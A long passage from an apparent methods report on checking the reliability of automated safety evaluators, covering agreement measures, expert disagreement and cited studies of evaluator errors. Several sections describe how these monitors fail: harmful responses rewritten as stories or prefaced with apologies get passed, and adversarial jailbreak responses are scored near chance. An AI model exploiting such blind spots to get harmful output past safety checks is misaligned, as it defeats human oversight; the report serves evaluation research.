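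Some evaluators give a probability of harm instead of a verdict. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 makes such an evaluator flag more responses, which reduces missed harms but increases false alarms. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) advise choosing the threshold on labelled data separate from the test data. Otherwise, both the threshold and the footprint will fit the test items unusually well.

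### Three ways to measure agreement on an item

Exact agreement is the simplest measure of performance. The evaluator gets 1 if its score matches the expert label and 0 if it doesn't. This works well when the only verdicts are harmful and acceptable, but on a longer scale a small difference gets the same 0 as a large one.

A laboratory can instead count a score as good if it is close enough to the expert label. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, measures agreement between its evaluator and human annotators with Cohen's kappa, (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With partial credit, kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for misinformation and from 0.64 to 0.67 on average overall.

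Giving an evaluator credit for near misses can hide missed harms. The scale used by Bentley and colleagues runs from "Best Practice" through "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" to "High Potential for Harm". A tolerance of one step would allow confusion between the first two ratings, which may be reasonable, but it would also allow a highly harmful response to be rated as suboptimal. Any tolerance should therefore stop at the boundary between acceptable and harmful responses.

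Correlation is also unsuitable, because it can stay high when an evaluator is consistently biased. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a study of evaluators that check factual answers, describes an evaluator that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Kappa is better at detecting this kind of bias, but like correlation, it describes a set of items. ISA needs a result for each item, so a laboratory can report kappa for a region but cannot enter it in the performance column.

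The third measure is expected agreement over repeated runs, because an evaluator may score the same item differently each time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same evaluator, and at least one rating in five differed from the evaluator's most common rating for that response. The evaluators in Bentley and colleagues' study were much more consistent, with alphas between 0.92 and 0.98 over five runs, perhaps because they answered specific questions instead of giving one overall rating.

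If an evaluator agrees with the expert in four runs out of five, its expected agreement on the item is 0.8. PRELIM can then label the result good if it meets an absolute standard chosen by the laboratory. That standard should match how the evaluator will be used. If the benchmark takes the majority verdict of five runs, that majority verdict is the algorithm under test. If the runs are independent, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time on an item will produce a correct majority about 94% of the time, but one that is right 40% of the time will do so only about 32% of the time, so voting makes its result worse.

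An evaluator can also be consistent without being accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the evaluators that Bentley and colleagues tested, had an alpha of 0.97 across its own runs, but it missed 22.6% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed in the most harmful category.

### Why plain agreement is unsafe

If experts label five of the 100 items in a region harmful, an evaluator that passes every response agrees with them on 95. If the region is a footprint, its purity is 95%, even though the evaluator missed all five harmful responses. Only 3.66% of the responses collected by Mishra and colleagues were harmful, so passing everything would have matched more than 96% of their labels.

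The same problem can occur when most responses are harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an automated evaluator's verdicts on simulated counselling with those of two experts. The evaluator agreed with one expert on 86.8% of the items, but kappa was only 0.33. The published rates imply that this expert labelled 82 of 91 items harmful, and that the evaluator passed only four of the other nine. An evaluator that labelled every item harmful would have agreed with this expert on 90%.

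Two rates describe these errors better. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable items that it passes. Collot and colleagues give an example with two evaluators and 1,000 items, of which 83 violate the policy:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harms | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
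| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Evaluator B agrees with the labels more often but misses almost twice as many harms. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is higher for A. Collot and colleagues recommend this measure for choosing an evaluator that will compare tested models. They show that the reported difference between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.61 for A. If two models violate the policy in 10% and 5% of responses, A will report rates of about 21% and 18%. These rates are far too high and about three percentage points apart instead of five, but they still put the models in the right order.

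Deciding whether to trust an evaluator's score for an individual item is a different task, and balanced accuracy suits it less well. In this example, balanced accuracy gives one missed harm the same weight as about 11 false alarms (917/83). In the region with five harmful items among 100, one missed harm would weigh as much as 19 false alarms (95/5). The weight depends on the share of harmful items in a region, not on how much damage a missed harm could do.

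### Separate footprints or explicit costs

A laboratory can measure the two kinds of error separately. To measure missed harms, it tests the evaluator on the items that experts label harmful and counts its performance as good on each one it flags. To measure false alarms, it uses the items that experts label acceptable and counts performance as good on each one the evaluator passes. An evaluator that passes everything scores 0% on the harmful items and 100% on the acceptable ones.

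Putting both results in one ISA table would leave every item with an empty cell. Smith-Miles and Muñoz advise against more than a few empty cells, and PRELIM treats a missing result as the worst possible one, so every acceptable item would count as a missed harm. Running ISA separately on harmful and acceptable items would avoid this, but the two maps would probably have different axes. It may be simpler to build one map from all the items and then run TRACE on it separately for the harmful and acceptable items.

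The laboratory could then consider accepting passes inside the footprint for catching harm, and flags inside the footprint for clearing acceptable responses. It should also check what share of the passes in each region are wrong, because that share rises as harmful items become more common, even if sensitivity stays the same. The number of expert labels also matters, because a region with only five harmful items provides little evidence either way.

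Another approach is to weight the two types of error. If a false alarm has weight 1 and a missed harm has weight c, the weighted total is 20c + 133 for evaluator A and 36c + 69 for evaluator B. A has the lower total whenever c is greater than 4. The laboratory can choose c based on the consequences of each error and use the same value across the map.

In ISA, these costs can affect the choice of features and axes, but PYTHIA and TRACE use only PRELIM's good and not-good labels. If "good" means no error, a missed harm and a false alarm are both "not good", and the footprint does not reflect their difference in cost. If the laboratory relaxes the standard so that false alarms also count as good, every acceptable item counts as a success whatever the verdict, and an evaluator that passes everything again has a purity of 95%. The laboratory therefore has to calculate the costs and the missed-harm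 rate for each region itself.

### Referral to an expert

If PYTHIA marks an item as having no strong algorithm, the laboratory should send it to an expert and ignore PYTHIA's default recommendation. For the two evaluators above, that default would be B, which has the higher average agreement but misses more harms. The laboratory should also send an expert any item that lies outside every region it has tested, or that lacks the features needed to place it on the map.

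The expert should not be listed in the table as another algorithm. Since the expert's score is the reference, the expert would be good on every item by definition. PYTHIA breaks ties in favour of the most precise prediction, so it would tend to select the expert for every item.

Comparing costs gives a more useful rule. Suppose an expert review costs one unit and a missed harm costs 50. Accepting a pass without review is then worthwhile only if the response has less than a 1/50, or 2%, chance of being harmful. In the region where the evaluator passes 100 items and five are harmful, the expected cost of accepting a pass is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units, so the laboratory should pay for the review. The same approach works for flags, using the cost of a false alarm. Both calculations assume that the expert's answer is correct.

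### How far experts agree

Even a high rate of agreement between people can hide disagreement about harm. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 responses, and their labels matched on 92.6%. Most of those matches were on responses that both considered harmless. One annotator labelled 161 responses harmful and the other 103, which means that they agreed on only 93 of the 171 that at least one of them considered harmful. The choice of annotator also changes the evaluator's apparent errors, as the published totals and agreement rates imply:

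| Reference | Responses labelled harmful | Evaluator's missed harms | Evaluator's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 161 | 23 | 25 |
| Annotator 2 | 103 | 9 | 69 |

Specialists can disagree even more than Mishra and colleagues' two annotators, who are not described as specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses about mental health on eight five-point scales. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. The correlation also falls when the responses are similar, so these low values don't mean that the psychiatrists' ratings were usually far apart. Their ratings typically deviated by about half a point, with larger deviations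 for suicidal ideation (0.60) than for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.46).

Many of the differences were systematic. On a scale for whether the AI made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot remove such disagreements, because they come from different clinical philosophies.

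The study by Bentley and colleagues suggests that a detailed scoring rule can still help. Their clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the psychiatrists. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, including whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. They all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback between batches, which may have increased their agreement. For a benchmark, a written rule could settle whether a reminder is required, even if some psychiatrists would prefer a different one.

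Even with detailed rules, the three clinicians who rated each conversation split two to one on 25% of the 450 items. When two clinicians differed, the most common combination was "Best Practice" from one and "High Potential for Harm" from the other. A majority-vote label therefore sometimes hides a serious disagreement.

People are especially likely to disagree about how to label items that are difficult for evaluators. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Kappa between annotators was 0.55 after the four-point ratings were reduced to two classes. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people agreed with the dataset's labels on 88.1% of basic queries but only 72.6% of responses written to lie close to the policy boundary. Both projects deliberately chose difficult cases, so these figures don't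 apply to ordinary benchmark items. But a region where an evaluator seems to fail may contain many items that people also find hard to label.

### More raters and a third label

Having several raters label each item can correct careless mistakes. If three experts each label an item correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is correct 97.2% of the time. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Increasing this to three ratings per item improved the choice of evaluator more than any other change they tested. A majority vote is less helpful when raters apply different standards, because the result then depends on which raters the laboratory invites.

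Adjudication means resolving a disagreement after the experts have labelled the item independently. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, used two annotators who both labelled 45 of the responses. Their initial kappa was 0.66, and they settled every disagreement by discussion. A laboratory that does this should keep the original labels, since the final ones make a disputed item look as certain as an obvious one. It should also record why the experts disagreed. An expert who overlooked a sentence can correct the label, but if the rule was vague, the laboratory can clarify it and relabel similar items.

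If neither step settles the matter, the item needs a third label, "experts disagree". Raters can help identify such items if the form lets them mark more than one answer as reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the answers a rater considers reasonable a "response set". The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers nine models and 11 rating tasks. When raters had to choose a single answer, the usual validation methods selected evaluators that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

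*MHSafeEval* left out items on which an expert gave a neutral verdict. This makes agreement easier to calculate, but removing these items from an ISA map would make difficult regions look safer and emptier than they are. It would be better to keep them on the map, exclude them from the missed-harm and false-alarm rates, and report their share in each region. PYTHIA's method could also train a separate classifier to predict where experts will disagree.

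Suppose a region has 100 items, and the experts are split on 20 of them. Two evaluators each match the majority label on 90 items. The first evaluator's ten errors are all on disputed items, while the second's are all on items where the experts were unanimous. Both have the same purity, but only the second has made clear mistakes. The laboratory still should not accept the first evaluator's scores on the disputed items, because there is no settled answer to check them against.

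The laboratory can ask the people responsible for the safety policy to decide a disputed item, since another expert's opinion might not settle it, or it can report the benchmark score under each interpretation. For the 1,050 responses that Mishra and colleagues had two people label, the harmful share would be 9.8% by one annotator's standard and 15.3% by the other's.

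## Where do automated safety evaluators go wrong?

Some of the lowest recorded accuracies for automated evaluators come from adversarial tests, which use prompts written to draw harmful responses from a model. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares four evaluators' judgments with human labels on responses from such tests. On average, the evaluators were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

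The researchers gave 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests ("behaviours") to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five prompting methods: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. People then labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and any label of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers supplied 2,370 of these labels and a labelling service supplied the other 4,272. When the researchers rechecked 90 assignments, they reached the same verdict of harmful or harmless in 95% of cases. They tested four evaluators: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

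### Near-chance accuracy on balanced data

People labelled 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) harmful and the other 5,205 (78%) harmless, though the paper swaps the two percentages. An evaluator that called every response harmless would have matched 78% of the labels, so the researchers took equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and prompting method. This left 2,746 responses, on which an evaluator that always gave the same verdict would match 50% of the labels.

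Accuracy on this balanced set depended on the combination of evaluator, prompting method and tested model. HarmBench's classifier correctly scored 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct prompting, but 58% of Gemma 27B's. Llama's responses to direct prompting were among the hardest to score and Gemma's were considerably easier, so a laboratory could not correct for the prompting method without knowing the model. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to score on average. Accuracy also varied between topics, and varied widely between individual behaviours.

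A better threshold would not have solved the problem, because JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. AUROC is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

Errors of this size can change the conclusions of a safety test. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful prompting method. It became the least successful after the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the evaluator's precision to remove the flags that people had not confirmed.

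### When evaluators agree and are wrong

If several evaluators give the same verdict, it is tempting to accept it without review. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this idea with a concordance score:

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of evaluators that label a response harmful. The score is 1 when all four evaluators agree, 0 when they split evenly and 0.19 when they split three to one. The researchers averaged the score over the responses to each behaviour and compared it with accuracy. On several behaviours, the evaluators were almost unanimous and still contradicted the human labels, so agreement did not reliably imply correctness.

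The team also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at most one of the four evaluators scored correctly. The responses come from a dataset balanced in the same way as the 2,746 above. If it is the same dataset, the 971 make up 35% of it. Four evaluators guessing independently by coin toss would have at most one correct score on 31% of responses, so the size of the set is weak evidence that evaluators share weaknesses.

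A second test gives stronger evidence that the evaluators share errors. The researchers held out one evaluator at a time and selected the responses that the other three had all scored wrongly. Three of the four evaluators were right on 51% to 59% of all responses, but on only 17% to 30% of the ones selected this way. If the evaluators' errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. A laboratory that skipped expert review whenever its evaluators agreed would accept many of these shared mistakes.

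### What happens when people label only flagged responses

Before anyone labelled the responses, the researchers ran them through a fifth evaluator, StrongREJECT, and kept only those it flagged as harmful. Most adversarial prompts fail, so labelling everything would have spent the budget on obvious refusals. However, the filter also removed the easy cases, and StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response that remained.

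An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and that a filter flags 180:

| Responses | Number | Evaluator correct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by the filter | 90 | 85 |
| Harmless, flagged by the filter | 90 | 10 |
| Harmful, passed by the filter | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless, passed by the filter | 810 | 810 |
| All | 1,000 | 905 |

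The evaluator is right on 90.5% of all 1,000 responses, but on only 95 (53%) of the 180 in the region that the filter selected. That region matters because it contains all the false alarms, which make up 80 of the 165 responses that the evaluator flags.

The near-chance accuracies in the study were likewise measured only on responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, and the same evaluators may be much more accurate across all responses. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the study can't show how often evaluators miss harm in them.

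The labelling rule may also explain some of the disagreement. Annotators counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. An evaluator with a narrower definition of harm would disagree with such labels even if it applied that definition perfectly.

The models are also old by late-2026 standards. HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B, and the largest tested model has 32 billion parameters. The researchers did not test proprietary models, partly because companies change or withdraw them without notice. None of the four evaluators is a large general-purpose model of the kind many benchmarks now use.

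### ReliableBench as a one-dimensional map

The same team's other dataset, ReliableBench, is a rough one-dimensional version of an ISA map. The researchers ranked the behaviours by the evaluators' average accuracy and kept the 41 easiest. This raised average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% (the paper's text) or 53% (a figure caption).

The 41 behaviours correspond to a footprint. But the behaviours are ranked by measured accuracy, so a new behaviour, unlike a new item on an ISA map, can't be placed until people have labelled responses to it.

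The 70% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to measure the improvement. Suppose all 100 behaviours were equally difficult, with a true accuracy of 57%, and each had about 27 labelled responses. Some would look easier than others by chance. The 41 highest would average about 61% if the four evaluators' errors were independent and about 66% if they always coincided. The reported 70% is higher than either, so some behaviours probably are easier to score, but part of the gain is likely due to chance.

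The researchers checked that the ranking held up across the tested models and prompting methods, but this does not remove this bias. A fairer test would choose the behaviours using half the labels and measure accuracy on the other half. Even a true accuracy of 70% would be far too low to replace an expert. Discarding the other 59 behaviours would also stop the benchmark from measuring the risks they represent.

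### Style, apologies and layout

A change of style can increase errors even when the harmful content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the evaluators' verdicts and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The numbers of missed harms among the 50 harmful responses were as follows:

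| Evaluator | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

With stories, the HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful responses as before. Its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because its false alarms also fell, from 11 to 7. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harmful responses, but it raised more false alarms. A region of stories could therefore belong in one evaluator's footprint for catching harm but not in another's. The sample is small, and WildGuard's increase is only five responses.

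Apologies can also affect evaluators' verdicts. Language models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology usually accompanies a safe response. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether evaluators rely on this association, using 11 general-purpose models as evaluators and 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts. In one test, the evaluators judged whether a response or an otherwise identical copy with an opening apology was safer, so the correct answer was always a tie.

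The researchers subtracted the original response's win rate from that of its apologetic copy. The difference was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o, but −2 for Command R Plus and −49 for Command R, which preferred the version without an apology. In a more realistic test, the evaluators compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and switching the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29. Order doesn't matter in a benchmark that scores one response at a time, but the effect of an apology could be larger or smaller there.

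Evaluators that agreed with people more often were not necessarily more robust. Larger models matched the human majority more often than smaller models from the same family, but they were not consistently less sensitive to apologies. Overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71%, and every evaluator was below 60% on self-harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also formed a jury from three models with strong agreement or opposing biases. The jury's majority vote was much less sensitive than most single evaluators, but apologies and order still affected it.

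If most safe responses in a validation sample contain an apology, an evaluator can score well by recognising apologies. It will then make errors when a tested model apologises but complies, or refuses without apologising. A researcher can record whether each item contains an apology, so an apology, like fiction, is a candidate feature for an ISA map.

Layout is even easier to record. RAND, a research organisation, released a tool that makes controlled changes to benchmark items and checks the evaluator's new verdicts. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The changes included extra spaces or blank lines, paraphrases, longer versions, and rewrites that reversed the correct label. On HarmBench, the evaluators' average scores were 50% to 62% for the three layout changes, 72% for paraphrases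 and 77% for longer versions.

Dev and colleagues describe the evaluators as robust on HarmBench, but the four models' mean scores were only 60% to 74%. The samples were small, with ten items each from HarmBench and FORTRESS, a test of national security and public safety risks. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. Each score is the share of altered items on which the evaluator's verdict matched the expected label, so it combines errors caused by the alteration with errors the evaluator would have made anyway. A laboratory would need to score the unaltered items as well to tell them apart.

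The tool also edited 16 records of AI agents at work, taken from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. It produced one version of each record in which the agent broke the benchmark's rules and another in which it followed them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this test, missed five of the 16 violations and raised one false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and raised four false alarms. Both were 81% accurate overall.

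### Replacing the evaluator or rewording its instructions

Another way to find unreliable areas is to keep the responses fixed and change the evaluator. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) did this with Garak, an open-source tool that sends a model many kinds of adversarial prompt and reports how often they succeed. Most of Garak's built-in evaluators are simple rules, such as keyword searches. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models and scored them with both the built-in evaluators and Grok 4.1, a general-purpose language model.

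The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 prompt categories, and on more than half in six of them. The rate ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in another. To estimate which evaluator was right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 unstable categories. The table shows how often each evaluator matched those labels overall and in four of the categories:

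| Garak category | Built-in evaluator | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen | 21% | 95% |
| Topic | 51% | 60% |
| Leak Replay | 88% | 79% |
| All 22 | 72% | 89% |

Grok was much better than the built-in rules overall, but the rules did better in four categories, including Leak Replay. Using Grok in 17 of the 22 categories and the rules in the rest gave 89.9% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for using Grok in all 22. The gain is small, and the researchers used the same labels to choose the 17 categories and to measure the gain. A majority vote of Grok and two other language models was 88.1% accurate, slightly worse than Grok alone.

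These accuracies depend on GPT-5.2's labels being right. The paper's first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Ten of the 14 disagreements were in three categories, including Topic, so the low scores there may partly reflect errors in GPT-5.2's labels.

Changing an evaluator's instructions can have effects as large as changing the model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to score six models' responses to all 400 HarmBench prompts. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

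Most of the variation came from copyright prompts, whose harmful-response rate changed by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, compared with 5.4 for misinformation and 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench but account for almost 80% of the variation if each topic's range is weighted by its number of prompts. The rate for harassment didn't change, because the evaluator found none of those responses harmful under any version. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows where verdicts are unstable but can't show which instructions produce the right ones.

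Stability can also depend on how researchers measure it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) translated English responses into five languages and tested whether six evaluators gave each version the same verdict. It concludes that evaluators are less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on overt harms such as violence. Krippendorff's alpha supports this conclusion. For Command A, the alpha was 0.37 on the safety of responses about violence and similar harms, but 0.09 on advice and automated decisions.

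Four of the six evaluators had higher simple agreement on advice than on violence, the reverse of the pattern in alpha. Command A's verdicts, for example, matched 95% of the time on violence and 99% on advice. Its alpha was low for advice because alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is very likely when an evaluator gives almost every response the same verdict, as Command A did. Without expert labels, neither measure can show whether those verdicts were correct.

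### Changing the safety policy

Since an item includes its scoring rule, an evaluator should change its verdict when a new rule requires it. Alloula and colleagues tested this with two altered policies. One allowed any mention of self-harm and prohibited any sexual content. The other prohibited every mention of a sensitive subject, even a request for self-harm support. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, these policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the 13 evaluators changed only about 5% on average. At that rate, an evaluator that was perfect under the original policy and made only correct changes would still be wrong on more than 10% of the prompts.

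When the researchers removed the original policy from the instructions, accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points. High agreement under a conventional policy is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator is applying the policy in its instructions, because the evaluator may have learned a similar standard during training.

The evaluators were more flexible when the task had nothing to do with safety. Under a rule that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them scored every test item correctly. The exceptions included Claude models, which misjudged at least 15% of the items that were harmful in the ordinary sense but did not involve sport. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" more than doubled the evaluators' response to the altered policies. This suggests that they understood the new rules but their safety training interfered. The evaluators that adapted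 best were not consistently the most accurate under the ordinary policy, so an agreement rate would not have identified them.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found a much stronger response to a different kind of change. They asked four small commercial models to score records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Half the main sample consisted of ambiguous cases, which people label differently under strict and lenient standards, so many verdicts should have changed. Evaluators may be better at applying a looser version of a familiar standard than at reversing their verdicts on a whole subject.

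The same evaluators also reacted to changes to the policy that should have made no difference. Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy, for example by moving all the exceptions to the beginning, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning stayed the same. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, in addition to those that changed when the researchers just repeated the test. Between 18% and 43% of the verdicts that changed under such rewrites were on cases that people found clear. Even a clearer version of the same policy could therefore change an evaluator's footprint.

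### Stronger evaluators in late 2026

Newer models perform better in some of these tests. Weng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, and found that its verdicts changed no more often after equivalent rewrites than after repetition. Clear cases still made up 31% of the changed verdicts, but far fewer verdicts changed overall.

Several recent studies also report high agreement between automated evaluators and people on safety. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares Claude with one annotator on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 for whether the tested model had complied unsafely. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a majority vote of three open-weight models matched human labels on about 94% of responses, in a sample split equally between harmful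 and harmless responses. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-oss-safeguard judged whether the tested model's reasoning had recognised a safety problem, and matched the human majority on 93 of 100 responses to StrongREJECT prompts.

The best general-purpose evaluators may do even better on tasks with detailed rules. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions about whether AI agents had followed written instructions. But those decisions did not concern safety, and none of the three safety samples consists of adversarial responses that another evaluator had already flagged. An evaluator could therefore do well on all of these samples and still be inaccurate on the kind of response that *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines. A laboratory that wants to use a current model on such responses would have to collect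 labels for them.

Many projects also still use small evaluators because they cost less. *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026) scores fifteen benchmarks by majority vote of Qwen 3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. All three gave the same verdict on only 22% of about 280,000 responses. With two possible verdicts, three coin tosses would agree 25% of the time. The benchmarks test general knowledge as well as safety, so the figure does not isolate safety judgements, but a majority vote is hard to interpret when the evaluators agree so rarely.

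Adding more test items does not make up for poorly chosen evaluators. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculated how reliably evaluators could compare AI systems on four sets of general benchmark items. With nine evaluators, including an older model and a deliberately weak one, none of the sets could reach the conventional standard of reliability, however many items it contained. With six current models as the evaluators, three of the four sets could reach that standard.

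## Which properties of a test item can serve as features?

Fiction, apologies, harm topics and the wording of a policy can all affect how often an evaluator is wrong. ISA software accepts only numerical features, so a laboratory has to express such a property as a number for every item before using it on an ISA map. Neelofar and colleagues treat feature selection as central to ISA.

### What a good feature does

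An Instance Space Analysis of software testing started with 76 candidate features of Java classes, the units of code under test, and kept nine. The most prominent, efferent coupling, shows what to look for in a feature. It is the number of other classes on which a class depends, and its correlation with code coverage was between −0.53 and −0.57 for all six testing techniques. Engineers can count these dependencies before running any test, and the count is the same whichever technique they use. It is also easy to see why a class that relies on many others is hard to test.

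A feature for safety evaluators should meet the same four standards:

- The laboratory can obtain its value before an expert labels the item. Otherwise it could not place new items on the map.
- It is related to the evaluator's errors.
- It means something to a reader, so that people can describe a region in words, such as "long answers about medicine".
- Its value stays the same when the evaluator changes. Otherwise every update to the evaluator would move the items around the map.

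The value should also be available for nearly every item with a reasonable amount of computation. *ASlib* (2015), a library of data for research on algorithm selection, includes a set of logic problems described by 115 features. Calculating one group of these features ran out of time or memory on 37% of the problems, and took 8.8 seconds on average when it succeeded. Similarly, readability formulas designed for English give no valid score for a response in Japanese.

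### Features from formulas and records

Length, readability and the number of turns are easy to calculate. Length is a word count. The number of turns is the number of messages from the user, which may matter when someone spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. For readability, a common choice is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

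grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses features of this kind to predict when evaluators are reliable. These features include counts of words, sentences and paragraphs, counts of special types of word, and formulas for readability and ambiguity.

Grammatical features are quick to compute. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extracted 63 of them, such as the share of nouns, in 3 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, took about 1.6 seconds to classify a prompt. At those speeds, extracting the grammatical features of the 157,545 HELM Safety responses would take about eight minutes, while classifying the responses one at a time with GPT-4o-mini would take about 70 hours.

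Some text features mostly measure length. Zhang and colleagues studied lexical diversity, the number of different words in a prompt divided by its total number of words. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers this ratio. Across 10,000 prompts, lexical diversity had a correlation of 0.257 with the quality of models' responses, as rated by GPT-4. After Zhang and colleagues controlled for prompt length, the correlation fell to 0.024. A laboratory should therefore check whether a new text feature predicts anything that length does not.

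The benchmark's records usually include each item's language. Language is a promising feature because evaluators often default to middling scores in languages with little training data, according to earlier research reviewed in *JuICE* (2026). The laboratory should give each language its own column, with 1 for items in that language and 0 for the rest. If it numbered the languages from 1 to 10 in a single column, PILOT would treat language 5 as lying between languages 4 and 6.

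### Features from people

Harm topic also needs a column for each category. Benchmark developers normally assign the topic, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's 12 hazards, so the laboratory doesn't have to. But a response can differ in topic from its prompt. For example, a question about medication may lead to an answer about self-harm.

Another candidate feature is how much specialist knowledge it takes to judge an item. People could rate this as 0 if anyone can judge the response, 1 if some training helps, and 2 if only a specialist can judge it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which models gave deceptive answers that sounded harmful and fooled safety classifiers. If a set of chemical instructions contains a mistake that makes it useless, only a chemist may notice. Rating prompts instead of responses would save time. At a minute each, one person could rate the 1,945 prompts in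 the four HELM Safety benchmarks in about 32 hours, compared with 2,600 hours for all the responses.

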